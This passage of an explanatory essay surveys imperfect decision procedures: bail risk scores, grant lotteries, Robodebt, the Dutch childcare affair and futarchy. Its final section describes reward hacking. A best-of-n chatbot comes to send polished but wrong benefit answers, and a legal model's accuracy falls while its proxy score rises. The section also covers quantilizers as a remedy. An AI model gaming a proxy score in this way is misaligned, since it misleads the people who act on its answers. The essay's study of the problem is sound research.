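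Budish and colleagues report large gains in student satisfaction and perceived fairness in surveys taken before and after the switch. They were evaluating their own design, and different cohorts answered the surveys, which weakens the evidence somewhat. Unlike the Harvard comparison, this one covers two systems that students actually used. Later research found that students in schools of realistic size can gain more from misreporting their preferences than the theory for very large schools suggests. A faster algorithm that reduces this problem is now in use.

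### Risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia

A course allocation system makes the decision itself, whereas a risk score only advises a judge, who used to decide without one and may still disregard it.

Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. In the following months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, and rose more among those scored as low or moderate risk, according to a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, cited in The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits. An evaluation that ended after a few months would have measured an effect more than twice as large as the one that remained at the start of 2016.

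Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* also found that the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, probably because many of those spared bail would have paid it. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. Proponents had claimed that scores could greatly reduce jailing without harming public safety, based largely on what should happen if judges used the scores as intended.

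In Virginia, judges received a score predicting future offences when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response, but that neither public safety nor the rate of imprisonment detectably improved. A 2019 version of the paper reported that people with high scores got longer sentences, people with low scores got shorter ones, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

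Part of the explanation is that judges have aims other than preventing reoffending. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but Virginia's judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, whom courts have long regarded as less to blame. This leniency isn't necessarily a prediction error. But it means that age, one of the most informative factors in the formula, has little influence on sentences, and a simulation that assumes judges care only about reoffending will overstate the gain.

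Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges who override a risk score know something it leaves out. To illustrate what they had to measure, suppose a judge overrides a bail formula 100 times, releasing 50 people it would have jailed and jailing 50 it would have released. If 15 of the first group miss court and only eight of the second would have, she has added seven missed court dates without releasing any more people. The eight has to be estimated because people who are jailed have no chance to miss court, which is known as the selective labels problem.

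Angelova and colleagues report that 90% of judges in the city they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court that banned overrides would therefore do better on average but lose the judgment of its best judges. It could instead let judges keep the power to override if their past overrides had been good and stayed good in later cases.

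Elections provide a test of whether closer public attention makes judges use a score better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial barely changed.

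The way a county presents a score also affects decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, probably because it makes leniency less risky for judges, who can point to the official advice if a released defendant commits a crime. In the New York simulations, a formula that decided every case could have greatly reduced jailing without increasing crime. Kentucky and Virginia did not get similar results. Their formulas were different, so the shortfall doesn't isolate the effect of judicial discretion, but it is large enough to make any forecast that ignores discretion doubtful.

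### Lotteries for research grants

Funders usually rank research proposals by reviewers' scores and pay for as many as the budget allows. Near the cut-off, small differences in score decide who gets the money, although another panel might well have ranked the same proposals differently. Some funders now draw lots for part of the decision. *The Experimental Research Funder's Handbook*, from the Research on Research Institute, includes case studies of the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Swiss and Austrian science funds. Some schemes use the draw only for proposals near the cut-off, while the British Academy, which began its trial in 2022, enters every small-grant application that passes a quality threshold.

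A simple model shows that the difference matters a good deal. In the model, the true quality of proposals is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, reviewers' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the funder can support 20% of proposals.

| Rule | Average quality of funded proposals |
|---|---|
| Fund the top 20% by score | 0.78 |
| Fund the top 10%, then draw the rest from the next 20% | 0.73 |
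| Draw from the 60% that pass a threshold | 0.36 |
| Draw from all proposals | 0 |

A draw among proposals near the funding line loses 0.05, which a funder might easily offset by saving reviewers' time or reducing favouritism. A draw among all proposals that pass a low threshold loses 0.42, more than half of what reviewing achieves. If reviewers' errors were twice as large, that loss would be 0.24. So the claim that lotteries lose little holds for near-equal proposals, but not for every scheme called a partial lottery.

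Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that about 60% of applications have passed the Academy's threshold in each round, so the threshold excludes about 40%. Applications rose from around 600 a round before the switch to partial randomisation to more than 1,100 in the latest round. Thomas, Barnett and Emond found in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation … change the characteristics of applicants?* that the rise was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian applicants. This suggests that some people had not applied before because they expected reviewers to treat them unfairly, though other changes over the same period may have contributed to the rise.

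More applications bring drawbacks as well as benefits. If the budget stays the same, each applicant's chance falls by almost half, and nearly twice as many people spend weeks on a proposal. The published results cover who applies and who wins, but not the quality of the funded research. Even with a perfect measure of quality, a trial would need several thousand grants in each group to detect a loss of 0.05 in quality. For now, the case for lotteries rests on the argument about near-ties and the time lotteries may save.

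### Robodebt

Australian welfare recipients have to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fall as they earn more. Before 2015, when a person's reports did not match tax records, a government officer investigated and could ask the employer for payslips before claiming any money back. This was slow, so the government caught only some of the overpayments.

The scheme known as Robodebt took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it equally among the fortnights in which she might have earned it, and treated the result as her actual earnings. If she could not disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips from years before, the department claimed back any benefit above what she would have been due at that income. For example, a student might have no income and receive a benefit for 13 fortnights, then find a job and earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Averaging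 gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar over A$200, she appears to owe 13 × A$400 = A$5,200, although she actually owes nothing.

An academic who wrote a report on averaging for the official inquiry explains on Austaxpolicy that the method assumes stable earnings through the year, which are unlikely for casual workers and especially for students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. The *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Mortgage Business reports that unlawful debts totalling A$1.73 billion were claimed from more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

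The government had matched data before, but it had now removed the officer who checked whether a mismatch was a debt, and the department had stopped seeking payslips from employers itself. That slow step had compensated for the crude annual figures, so removing it was the kind of partial reform that, by the theorem of second best, can make outcomes worse. The burden of proof then fell on the recipients, many of whom were poor or ill or no longer had their records.

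The remaining safeguard, appeal to a tribunal, did detect the error. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal struck down averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme continued. The department could lose one case, cancel that debt and send the same letter to everybody else. If 5% of people with false debts appeal and all of them win, 95% of the false debts stand. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission called the system extremely rigid and wanted governments to tell people when their case is being decided by computer and how to challenge the outcome.

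Robodebt had gone through a pilot and could still have looked like a success, because a false debt that somebody pays brings in as much money as a real one. An agency that judges such a scheme by the amount it claims or collects will therefore count false debts, the scheme's worst errors, as savings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The algorithm was only part of what went wrong in the Dutch childcare allowance affair, although people often describe the affair as an algorithmic failure. The Netherlands pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their claims later. The tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should examine by hand. A letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate, acknowledges that one of the model's indicators had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and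 without Dutch nationality. NL Times reports that the authority scrapped the model for this reason.

Selection of this kind can also produce records that seem to justify it. If 5% of parents in each of two groups make a mistake, and officials check 40% of one group and 10% of the other, they will find mistakes by 2% of all parents in the first group and 0.5% in the second. Officials who estimate risk from those figures will conclude that parents in the first group are four times as likely to make mistakes, and will check even more of them.

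The law and the people applying it did most of the harm to families under suspicion. For years, officials and courts read the law so strictly that a parent who could document only nine-tenths of what she owed for childcare might have to repay the entire year's allowance, often many thousands of euros. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the 2024 report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, concluded that bad choices in designing and applying legislation had laid the basis for much of the misery, and that the state had treated people who made a small mistake as fraudsters.

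The procedure lacked a check on proportionality. Officials looked at individual files, and parents could go to court, but for years neither officials nor judges reduced a repayment to fit the size of the mistake. The highest administrative court changed its position only in October 2019. A perfectly unbiased risk model would have spread the same excessive demands more evenly across the population, which would have been fairer in one respect but would have helped few of the families who came under investigation.

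The Dutch senate's letter also cites a finding by the accountancy firm PwC that using the risk scores in joint enforcement work with other agencies had not directly led officials to correct or stop benefits. This narrows the criticism of the model in that use but doesn't rebut the charge of discrimination, since being singled out for investigation is a burden even when it leads to no further action.

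### What separates the gains from the failures

Wharton knew how students felt about the auction before replacing it. Kentucky and Virginia had years of records from before their reforms. In the two welfare scandals, governments knew that the old checks missed some overpayments and were under pressure to recover more. But a full baseline also includes how often the old process accused people who owed nothing. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a tougher process is more accurate or just harsher.

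Plentiful outcome data can also mislead. If Budish and Cantillon had judged the draft by the lists that students submitted in July, they would have credited it with giving students what they wanted, even though many had asked for something other than what they wanted. They avoided this mistake by using the May survey, which was not used to assign courses. A welfare agency could do something similar by having independent staff recheck random samples of the debts it claims and of the cases where it claims none.

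Appeals supply such information at no extra cost, but it improves the procedure only if someone uses the rulings to correct the rule as well as the individual case. An agency could agree beforehand to suspend automatic decisions if appellants win more than, say, a fifth of their appeals. Few people appeal, and those who do are not typical, so appeals are better for detecting problems than for estimating the error rate.

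Being able to reverse a procedure limits the damage when other safeguards fail. Wharton allocates courses afresh each semester and could have gone back to its auction. Judges in Kentucky gradually returned to their old practice, although nobody repealed the law. The Australian government could refund money, but the royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. A procedure whose errors fall on people with no savings needs much stronger evidence before it starts than one that might give a student her sixth-choice course instead of her third.

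The American courts had a measured baseline, appeals, reversible rules and decent records, and still gained little, so these conditions do not guarantee an improvement. They seem to do more to prevent disasters than to produce gains. Gains also require that the new process makes better decisions and that people follow it.

Another reason for caution is that the adoptions researchers study are not a random sample. Economists wrote about Harvard because it had unusually good data and about Wharton because they had designed its system, while parliaments investigate disasters. Out of 1,000 adoptions, perhaps 500 help a little, 450 change nothing and 50 are disasters. If researchers study 2% of the harmless adoptions and inquiries examine 40% of the disasters, the literature will contain 19 harmless adoptions and 20 disasters, and a reader will think that about half of all new procedures end in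 disaster. Designers who publish only their successes would bias that impression in the other direction. To learn how often imperfect procedures succeed, someone would have to list a set of adoptions as they happen and follow all of them.

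## Decision markets as a disputed case

Following every adoption would take years. The economist Robin Hanson proposed judging a policy before anyone adopts it by letting people bet on its results. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, he says he concluded that our best institutions most often go wrong by failing to pool what different people know. Betting markets can pool this knowledge because anyone who knows that a price is wrong can profit by trading until it is right. A **decision market** is a betting market whose prices estimate an outcome under each option and are used to choose between the options. Hanson calls government by decision market **futarchy**.

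### How futarchy works

Voters or their representatives first choose a measure of success. Suppose a city scores itself every year on an index of income, health and safety that runs from 0 to 100, and is considering a tram line. It opens two markets. In the first, each contract pays $1 for every point on the index five years from now, provided the city builds the line. If it doesn't build, the operator cancels the trades and returns the money. The second market has the same contracts, but its trades stand only if the city doesn't build. If contracts trade at $62 in the first market and $60 in the second, the city builds the line and the operator cancels the trades in the second market.

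When a government uses decision markets, people vote on an index of what they want and bet on which policies will raise it. A company could use its share price as the index, for instance to decide whether to dismiss its chief executive. The index is a proxy, and a bad one will lead to bad decisions however good the traders are. But the market only has to rank the real alternatives, as Demsetz recommended.

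### Conditional and causal estimates

W is the measure of success. The price in the market conditional on building is an estimate of E[W | build], the average result in the cases where the city builds. To decide well, the city needs E[W | do(build)], the average result if it built the line regardless of what else was true. These can differ a great deal. For example, a company's shares may do badly when its board dismisses the chief executive because boards tend to dismiss people after bad news, even if the dismissal itself didn't lower the price.

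The blogger Dynomight illustrated the problem with a two-coin example, which Hanson quotes and analyses in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B lands the same way every time, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and cancels the other market. A day before the close, everyone learns which way coin B lands.

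Until then, coin A is the better choice by one percentage point. But a trader should pay far more than 59 cents for a contract on coin B. If B always lands heads, the contract's price will rise to about $1, the organiser will flip B, and she will win. If B always lands tails, the price will collapse, the organiser will flip A instead, and she will get her money back. She therefore wins nearly every time her bet isn't refunded. Bolton Bailey ran this experiment on Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, and traders soon pushed the price of the coin B contract to about 90 cents.

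Hanson accepts the arithmetic. If there is a chance α that the wrong coin wins after the reveal, the price of B beforehand should be

0.59(1 − α)/(0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α).

This equals 0.90 when α is about 14%, so the traders behaved as if they expected the right choice about six times in seven.

The biased price did no harm in Bailey's experiment because the choice came after the reveal, when the prices were right. If everything goes as planned, this procedure produces heads 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 83.6% of the time, much more often than flipping coin A every time. Only someone who chose coin B based on the prices before the reveal would have made a mistake, and their chance of heads would have been one percentage point lower than with coin A.

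Dynomight then described a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Every day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the markets close immediately and a 1-in-30 chance that everyone learns what coin B is. The choice therefore comes before the reveal half of the time. If B leads before the reveal, its contracts count in all of those cases, and in the other half only if B always lands heads. Their value is

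0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74.

So B leads, and in half of all runs the organiser flips the worse coin. With these numbers the mistake is again only one percentage point. But B would still lead if its chance of always landing heads were 45%, and the mistake would then be 15 percentage points.

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as low prices cancel the bets. Suppose two traders agree about what happens when the option wins but disagree about what it would have done in cases where it loses. They get their money back in the cases where they disagree, so every possible bet has the same expected payout for both of them. They will therefore bid the same price, even though they have different beliefs about the option's effect.

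### Hanson's reply

Hanson had discussed this problem since 1999 under the name "decision selection bias". He attributes it to information that arrives after traders set a price and then influences the decision, as in both coin examples. He advises avoiding this sequence.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson describes a board that knows exactly what its company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. The price for each option then averages over only the cases in which the board would choose it, so the market can recommend keeping an executive the company should dismiss. Hanson designed this as a worst case, and he draws other patterns of uncertainty to argue that the problem is rare overall. However, the frequency of the bias among the patterns he drew doesn't establish how often real boards face a pattern that produces it.

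He suggests several remedies. An organisation can announce the time of the decision in advance and use the average price over a short period just before it, so that little new information can emerge in between. It can also let insiders trade, so that prices reflect what the decision-makers know. However, an insider who both trades and decides can choose whichever option makes her bets pay off. Letting the prices determine the decision automatically is safer.

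If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would add "wait" as a third option and hold a new market before each possible decision. In the coin example, flipping coin A now is worth 60 cents, while waiting for the reveal is worth 83.6 cents if the reveal is sure to come before the deadline. A decision based on a market with all three options should therefore be to wait.

The last remedy is to make some decisions at random. An organisation might roll two dice and, if both show a one, flip a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Bets that count only when the coin is flipped give a causal estimate, because the result of the flip is unrelated to anything else.

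### The bronze bull

According to a more radical criticism, markets create the bias themselves, even when prices alone determine the decision. For example, someone might propose spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The project would slightly reduce national welfare. But if traders think a market would approve such a project only when the economy is strong, contracts that pay out after approval will be valuable.

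Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and welfare without the bull is 1.5 in good times and 1.0 in bad times. The bull lowers welfare by 0.05 in either case. The market approves it with probability 0.7 in good times and 0.3 in bad times. Because the odds are even, Bayes' theorem gives a 70% chance of good times after approval and a 30% chance after rejection. The two prices should be

approval: 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.05 = 1.30

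rejection: 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.15.

The market scores the bull at +0.15 and adopts it. The bull itself contributes −0.05 to that score, and what approval suggests about the economy contributes +0.20. The market could also reject a bailout that would raise welfare by 0.05, if markets tended to approve bailouts only in bad times. With the two probabilities exchanged, the bailout would score −0.20 + 0.05 = −0.15.

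The bias shrinks when traders are fairly sure about the economy. If good times are 90% likely, the bias falls from 0.20 to about 0.08. The prices are therefore least reliable when traders are most uncertain, which is also when an organisation has most reason to consult a market.

On this argument, a groundless belief about bulls might also persist because it makes private information more profitable to use, even though the public pays for the bull. A trader who learns that a recession is coming would ordinarily have to bet in both markets, and her money would earn nothing in the one where the operator cancels the bets. If everyone expects the bull to be rejected in bad times, she can put most of her money into the rejection market.

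The weak point is the assumption that approval is more likely in good times. If the prices are 1.30 and 1.15 whenever the decision comes, the market approves the bull every time, so approval is no evidence about the economy. Welfare after approval then averages 1.20, and a trader who sells approval contracts at 1.30 makes an average of 0.10 on each. The probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 make sense if news about the economy moves the prices shortly before the decision, which is the same sequence Hanson describes.

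The market can still make the wrong decision after sellers have brought the approval price down to 1.20, because the rejection price may still be 1.15. Rejection never happens, so nobody loses money by wrongly believing that it would signal a recession, and the market continues to approve the bull. A trader who noticed this could buy rejection contracts until their price passed 1.20, which would cause the rejection and leave her with contracts worth 1.25 on average. But she would need enough money to move the price, and she could not be sure whether the people selling to her were mistaken or knew something about the economy. Whether the false belief persists depends on how rich and how confident such traders are, which neither side has measured.

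### Deciding some cases by chance

The critics of futarchy also think randomisation cannot fix it. If a coin decides 5% of cases and all bets still count, the approval probabilities in the example move only from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.69 and 0.31, and the bull's score falls from +0.15 to +0.14. To turn the score negative, the coin would have to decide more than three-quarters of cases, leaving few for the market to decide.

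Hanson prefers a cheaper version, in which the organisation randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader of his post asked whether bets would have to be conditional on the decision being random. This concern applies to the example, where random rejections would make up only about one in 21 of all rejections and the rejection price would rise only from 1.15 to 1.16. Hanson's version does work well where the market always approves the bull, because all rejections are then random. Rejection contracts are then worth 1.25, and traders who value them differently lose money. The estimate for approval can still be wrong, as Hanson acknowledges.

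Letting bets count only when the coin decides gives a causal estimate, even if officials follow the prices in every other case. The objection is that this makes manipulation cheap. Suppose two contractors want a job worth $10 million to the winner. A coin decides 1% of the time, and otherwise officials pick the contractor with the higher market price 80% of the time. By bidding up its own market price, the worse contractor gains 0.99 × 0.8 × $10 million = $7.92 million on average. It loses its bets only when the coin decides and selects it, which happens one time in 200, so it could stake up to $1.58 billion before its expected loss exceeded its expected gain.

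Honest traders could profit by betting against it, but they too get paid only one time in 200. At an interest rate of 4%, someone who ties up $1 for a year needs a profit of more than $8 in that one case. The required profit falls to about 20 cents if the coin flip comes soon after trading and the operator returns the money after a week in nearly every case.

An idea that has so far only been proposed, in a reply to the critics, would lower that cost further. A company could sell "lottery collateral", claims that pay $1 only if the coin decides and selects a given option. A fair price would be half a cent, and traders could use the claims as security for bets that count only in the same event. The critic had objected that traders who bet without putting up money might default, so nothing would force them to bet honestly. Lottery collateral avoids this as long as the company that sells the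 claims can pay, and it could spread its risk over many unrelated markets. The manipulator could buy the same claims but would benefit less than the honest trader, because its main expense is the money it loses, while the honest trader's was tying up money.

### Would it still beat the incumbent?

Most of this dispute is about whether decision markets give unbiased estimates. But an organisation considering a decision market needs to know whether a biased one would make worse decisions than the committee, board or vote it would replace. A large bias may still do little damage, because it reverses a decision only when the true effect is smaller than the bias and in the opposite direction.

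Suppose proposals have true effects spread evenly between −m and m, and rejecting one leaves things as they are. A perfect process adopts every proposal with a positive effect and gains m/4 per proposal on average. A market that is accurate except for a bias b towards approval adopts everything with an effect above −b. As long as b is less than m, its average gain is

(m² − b²)/(4m).

If b is one-fifth of m, the market decides 10% of proposals wrongly but keeps 96% of the possible gain, because all its mistakes are small.

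An incumbent that decides correctly 60% of the time, with errors unrelated to the size of the effect, gets only 20% of the possible gain, because it adopts 60% of the good proposals and 40% of the equally numerous bad ones. A real committee probably makes fewer mistakes when a lot is at stake, so the table also includes an incumbent that errs only on the smallest effects. The table shows the largest bias, as a share of m, at which the market still does better than the incumbent.

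| Incumbent's accuracy | Errors unrelated to size | Errors only on the smallest effects |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.14 |

The bias in the bronze bull example was 0.20. If policies can change welfare by up to 0.5, this bias is 0.4 times the largest effect, and the market beats every incumbent in the middle column but only the least accurate one in the right-hand column. If policies can change welfare by at most 0.1, the market approves every policy and gains nothing on average, so even the 60% incumbent would do better.

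Futarchy therefore looks least promising for choosing national policies by national welfare, the use Hanson's critics attack. Few single policies affect national welfare as much as the difference between a boom and a recession. Dismissing a chief executive can greatly change a company's value, so the same bias would reverse fewer decisions there. A designer can also reduce the bias by choosing a measure that depends less on general conditions, such as how a city does compared with similar cities. If this reduced the gap between good and bad times from 0.5 to 0.1, the bull would score 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01 and the market would reject it.

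The table rests on two assumptions that are too favorable to the market. The first is that the market makes no other errors, although thin trading and manipulation could add some. The second is that proposals arrive by chance. Once promoters understand the bias, they will propose bad policies that look like signs of strength, much as defendants or applicants learn to exploit a scoring formula.

But the existing institution may have a similar bias. A legislature might reject a useful bailout because passing one would look like an admission that a crisis was coming, and a board might dismiss a good chief executive after a slump that hit the whole industry. Anyone who counts this kind of error against the market has to count it against the institution too.

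### Company markets

The best evidence that markets improve on existing experts comes from forecasting rather than from decisions. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), by Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, found that internal betting markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries had as much as 25% lower mean squared error than the forecasts of the companies' own experts. Like the forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence, the study compares a new process with an incumbent. But the gap between conditional and causal estimates does not arise when people only forecast a quantity such as sales.

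Ford also ran conditional markets, in which employees bet on whether customers would like a proposed car feature if the company tested it. Markets with high prices were roughly accurate. Traders seemed far too optimistic where prices were low or intermediate, since features whose prices fell below their starting level never reached the required level of customer interest.

Critics of futarchy see decision selection bias in this. An employee who thinks an in-car vacuum cleaner is a silly idea might still reason that if Ford tests it, someone there must know something in its favour. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found another possible explanation. Ford did not show some of the features to customers, and it may have cancelled the bets on those features instead of paying zero. If so, the traders were not wrong about them, and recording them as failures would make the prices look too optimistic. The data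 do not distinguish between the two explanations. Ford then changed the markets so that they no longer depended on customer research, because the results would have told employees too much about its plans. Nobody compared the cars Ford would have built with and without these markets.

### Futarchy in crypto organisations

Organisations built around a cryptocurrency usually let token holders vote on spending and rules. Some have tried futarchy, partly because their software can run the markets and carry out the decision automatically.

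Optimism, which runs a network of linked blockchains called the Superchain, is unusual in having compared futarchy with an existing institution, its Grants Council. It tested whether forecasters would choose better grant recipients than the council, as measured by growth in total value locked, the value of the assets people had deposited in a project. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the forecasters selected five projects, each of which received 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The forecasters bet with play money in markets that closed on June 12, 2025, according to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025).

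Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* reports that after about three months, the forecasters' projects had grown more than the Council's. But the forecasters had predicted growth of about $239 million, and the actual figure was about $31 million, according to a comment on Optimism's forum. A process that only has to rank projects can still work despite an error of this size, since the ranking stays the same if traders overestimate every project by the same factor. The error does show, however, that Optimism could not use the prices to estimate how much its money would achieve.

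Whether the comparison was fair is harder to settle. The same commenter pointed out that the Council usually evaluates detailed plans but here received only a list of projects, and that two of its choices apparently had no way to add to the measure. Some of the growth may have come from rising prices of the deposited assets. In Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a participant who had to present the Council's next budget objected that some projects the Council had scored low for using their grants inefficiently still appeared as successes for futarchy. A reply in the same forum discussion distinguishes picking projects that will grow from the growth obtained per token granted, and concedes that predictive accuracy was a weakness.

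Optimism's measure of success did not separate growth caused by a grant from growth that would have happened without it, so the trial could not test the main objection to futarchy. A project that would have grown by $20 million anyway would score higher than one that grew by $5 million only because of its grant. Optimism found that grants in general appeared to increase deposits, but that each project's earlier trend seemed to explain its later growth. The trial therefore rewarded forecasters for finding projects that were already doing well. With five projects, it also could not have measured a modest advantage.

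MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, has gone further by letting real-money markets make decisions. Since November 2023, at least 14 organisations have put at least 96 proposals to its markets. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* described adoption as limited, and named the startup Sanctum as the first Solana project to adopt the system fully. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* later counted six new token launches in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in each earlier quarter. MetaDAO also began reserving part of each token's trading funds for its decision markets to make them more liquid.

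In June 2026, holders of a token called ZKFG used a decision market to choose whether to accept a buyout that would pay them in digital dollars and wind up the arrangement. Solana Compass reports that after three days and $647,450 of trading, the token closed at $0.1614 in the market for accepting and $0.1545 in the market for refusing, a difference of about 4.5%. The buyout went through. Such cases are relatively easy for a decision market because the terms of the offer largely determine what holders receive if they accept. The price for refusing is more doubtful, since a refusal might have meant that traders had learned something good about the project. That price also can't be checked, because the buyout went ahead and nobody will find out what the token would have been worth without it.

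Share prices and token prices also suit futarchy better than national welfare does, because most holders want the price to rise and traders can watch it every day. Even the critic who used the bronze bull example allows that futarchy may suit crypto, because a token's value depends so much on confidence that a gesture signaling confidence may raise it. Success in crypto would therefore be weak evidence that futarchy would work for governments. People also retain some control over MetaDAO's markets. According to Blockworks, any three of six keyholders can remove or cancel a proposal.

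None of this use includes a good comparison with the token votes that futarchy replaced. Researchers simulated futarchy on past proposals from VitaDAO, an organisation that funds research on ageing, and the results agreed with the direction of the historical decisions. This agreement does not show that futarchy would have decided better. Traders on Manifold used a decision market to play rock-paper-scissors against another user and won four games to three, but a player choosing at random would also win such a match half the time.

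A proper trial would randomly assign proposals to a market or a vote and track the results under both. Detecting a six-point improvement would again take about a thousand cases per process, so MetaDAO's 96 proposals would be far too few, even if someone could determine afterwards which decisions had been right.

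## How hard an AI system should optimise

Futarchy can work only as well as the index of success its traders bet on. An AI system that chooses options by their score on some measure has the same weakness, and it can search far more options than a committee. The measure is nearly always a proxy, and the highest-scoring option may be one that no official would have considered.

Suppose a city uses a language model to answer residents' questions about benefits. Of every 100 answers, 49 are correct, 49 are vague and useless, and two are polished but wrong. A correct answer is worth 1 to the resident, a useless one 0, and a wrong one −2, because people act on it. A scoring program rates correct answers at 1 and useless ones at 0, but polish raises its ratings, so it gives the wrong ones 1.2. Across all 100 answers, the scores have a correlation of 0.69 with the true values, so the program looks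 like a good judge. The example adapts one with the same three probabilities in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026).

The city now has the model write several answers to each question and sends the resident the one with the highest score.

| Answers written | Correct answer sent | Wrong answer sent | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
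| 2 | 72% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 86% | 8% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 13% | 87% | 1.17 | −1.60 |

At first, selection mostly replaces useless answers with correct ones, but once few useless answers are left, it mostly replaces correct answers with wrong ones. Although the wrong answers were too rare to weaken the correlation much, they score highest, so a thorough search finds them. With ten answers to choose from, residents are no better off than with one, even though the average score of the selected answer has doubled and continues to rise with more answers.

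### Measured curves

Researchers have found the same rise and fall in real language models. They measure the strength of optimisation by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which starts at zero and grows as the model's answers become less like the original's. Picking the best of n answers gives a K of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for four answers and 8.0 for 8,192. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Leo Gao and two colleagues found in 2023 that true quality first rises like √K, then levels off or falls. A simple formula with this shape is a√K − bK, which peaks at √K = a/(2b). In this formula, optimising until K is four times its value at the peak loses the whole gain.

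Aouad and colleagues asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data behind the proxy. A large model with 70 billion parameters stood in for true preferences, and much smaller models learned to predict its choices from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of two answers. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

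where σ is the spread in quality among answers, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), the data can't support any further gain. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The best quality they observed followed this pattern closely. However, a formula using ln M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

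Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make true value rise and then fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, holds that optimisation systematically drives a model towards the flaws in its proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample. A scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest score does no harm. Whether optimisation does harm depends on whether the errors favour the options it finds. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for a broad family of methods, true value changes direction at most once as optimisation increases.

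Real performance can also fall from the start of optimisation. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model at three early points in its training. The proxy score rose each time, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 44% to 33%. By the end of training, the model had lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions, and its answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

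A designer who could see the true-value curve would stop at its peak, but the proxy gives no sign that the peak has passed.

### Taylor's quantilizer

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the **quantilizer**, a system designed to limit the damage without locating the peak. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. The designer starts with a trusted base, a list of possible actions with a probability for each, such as how often a competent official would take it. The system ranks the actions by estimated value and, starting from the top, keeps actions until their probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then chooses among them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it copies the base, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to actions in the base.

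The bound on harm takes two lines to derive. If the base takes action a with probability p(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability p(a)/q if it is in the top fraction and zero otherwise. (An action on the boundary falls in between.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the hidden harm of action a, and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a),

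where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking a. If ordinary practice does an average hidden harm of 0.001 per decision and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's average harm is at most 0.01. The designer has to know roughly how much harm the base does, but not which actions cause it.

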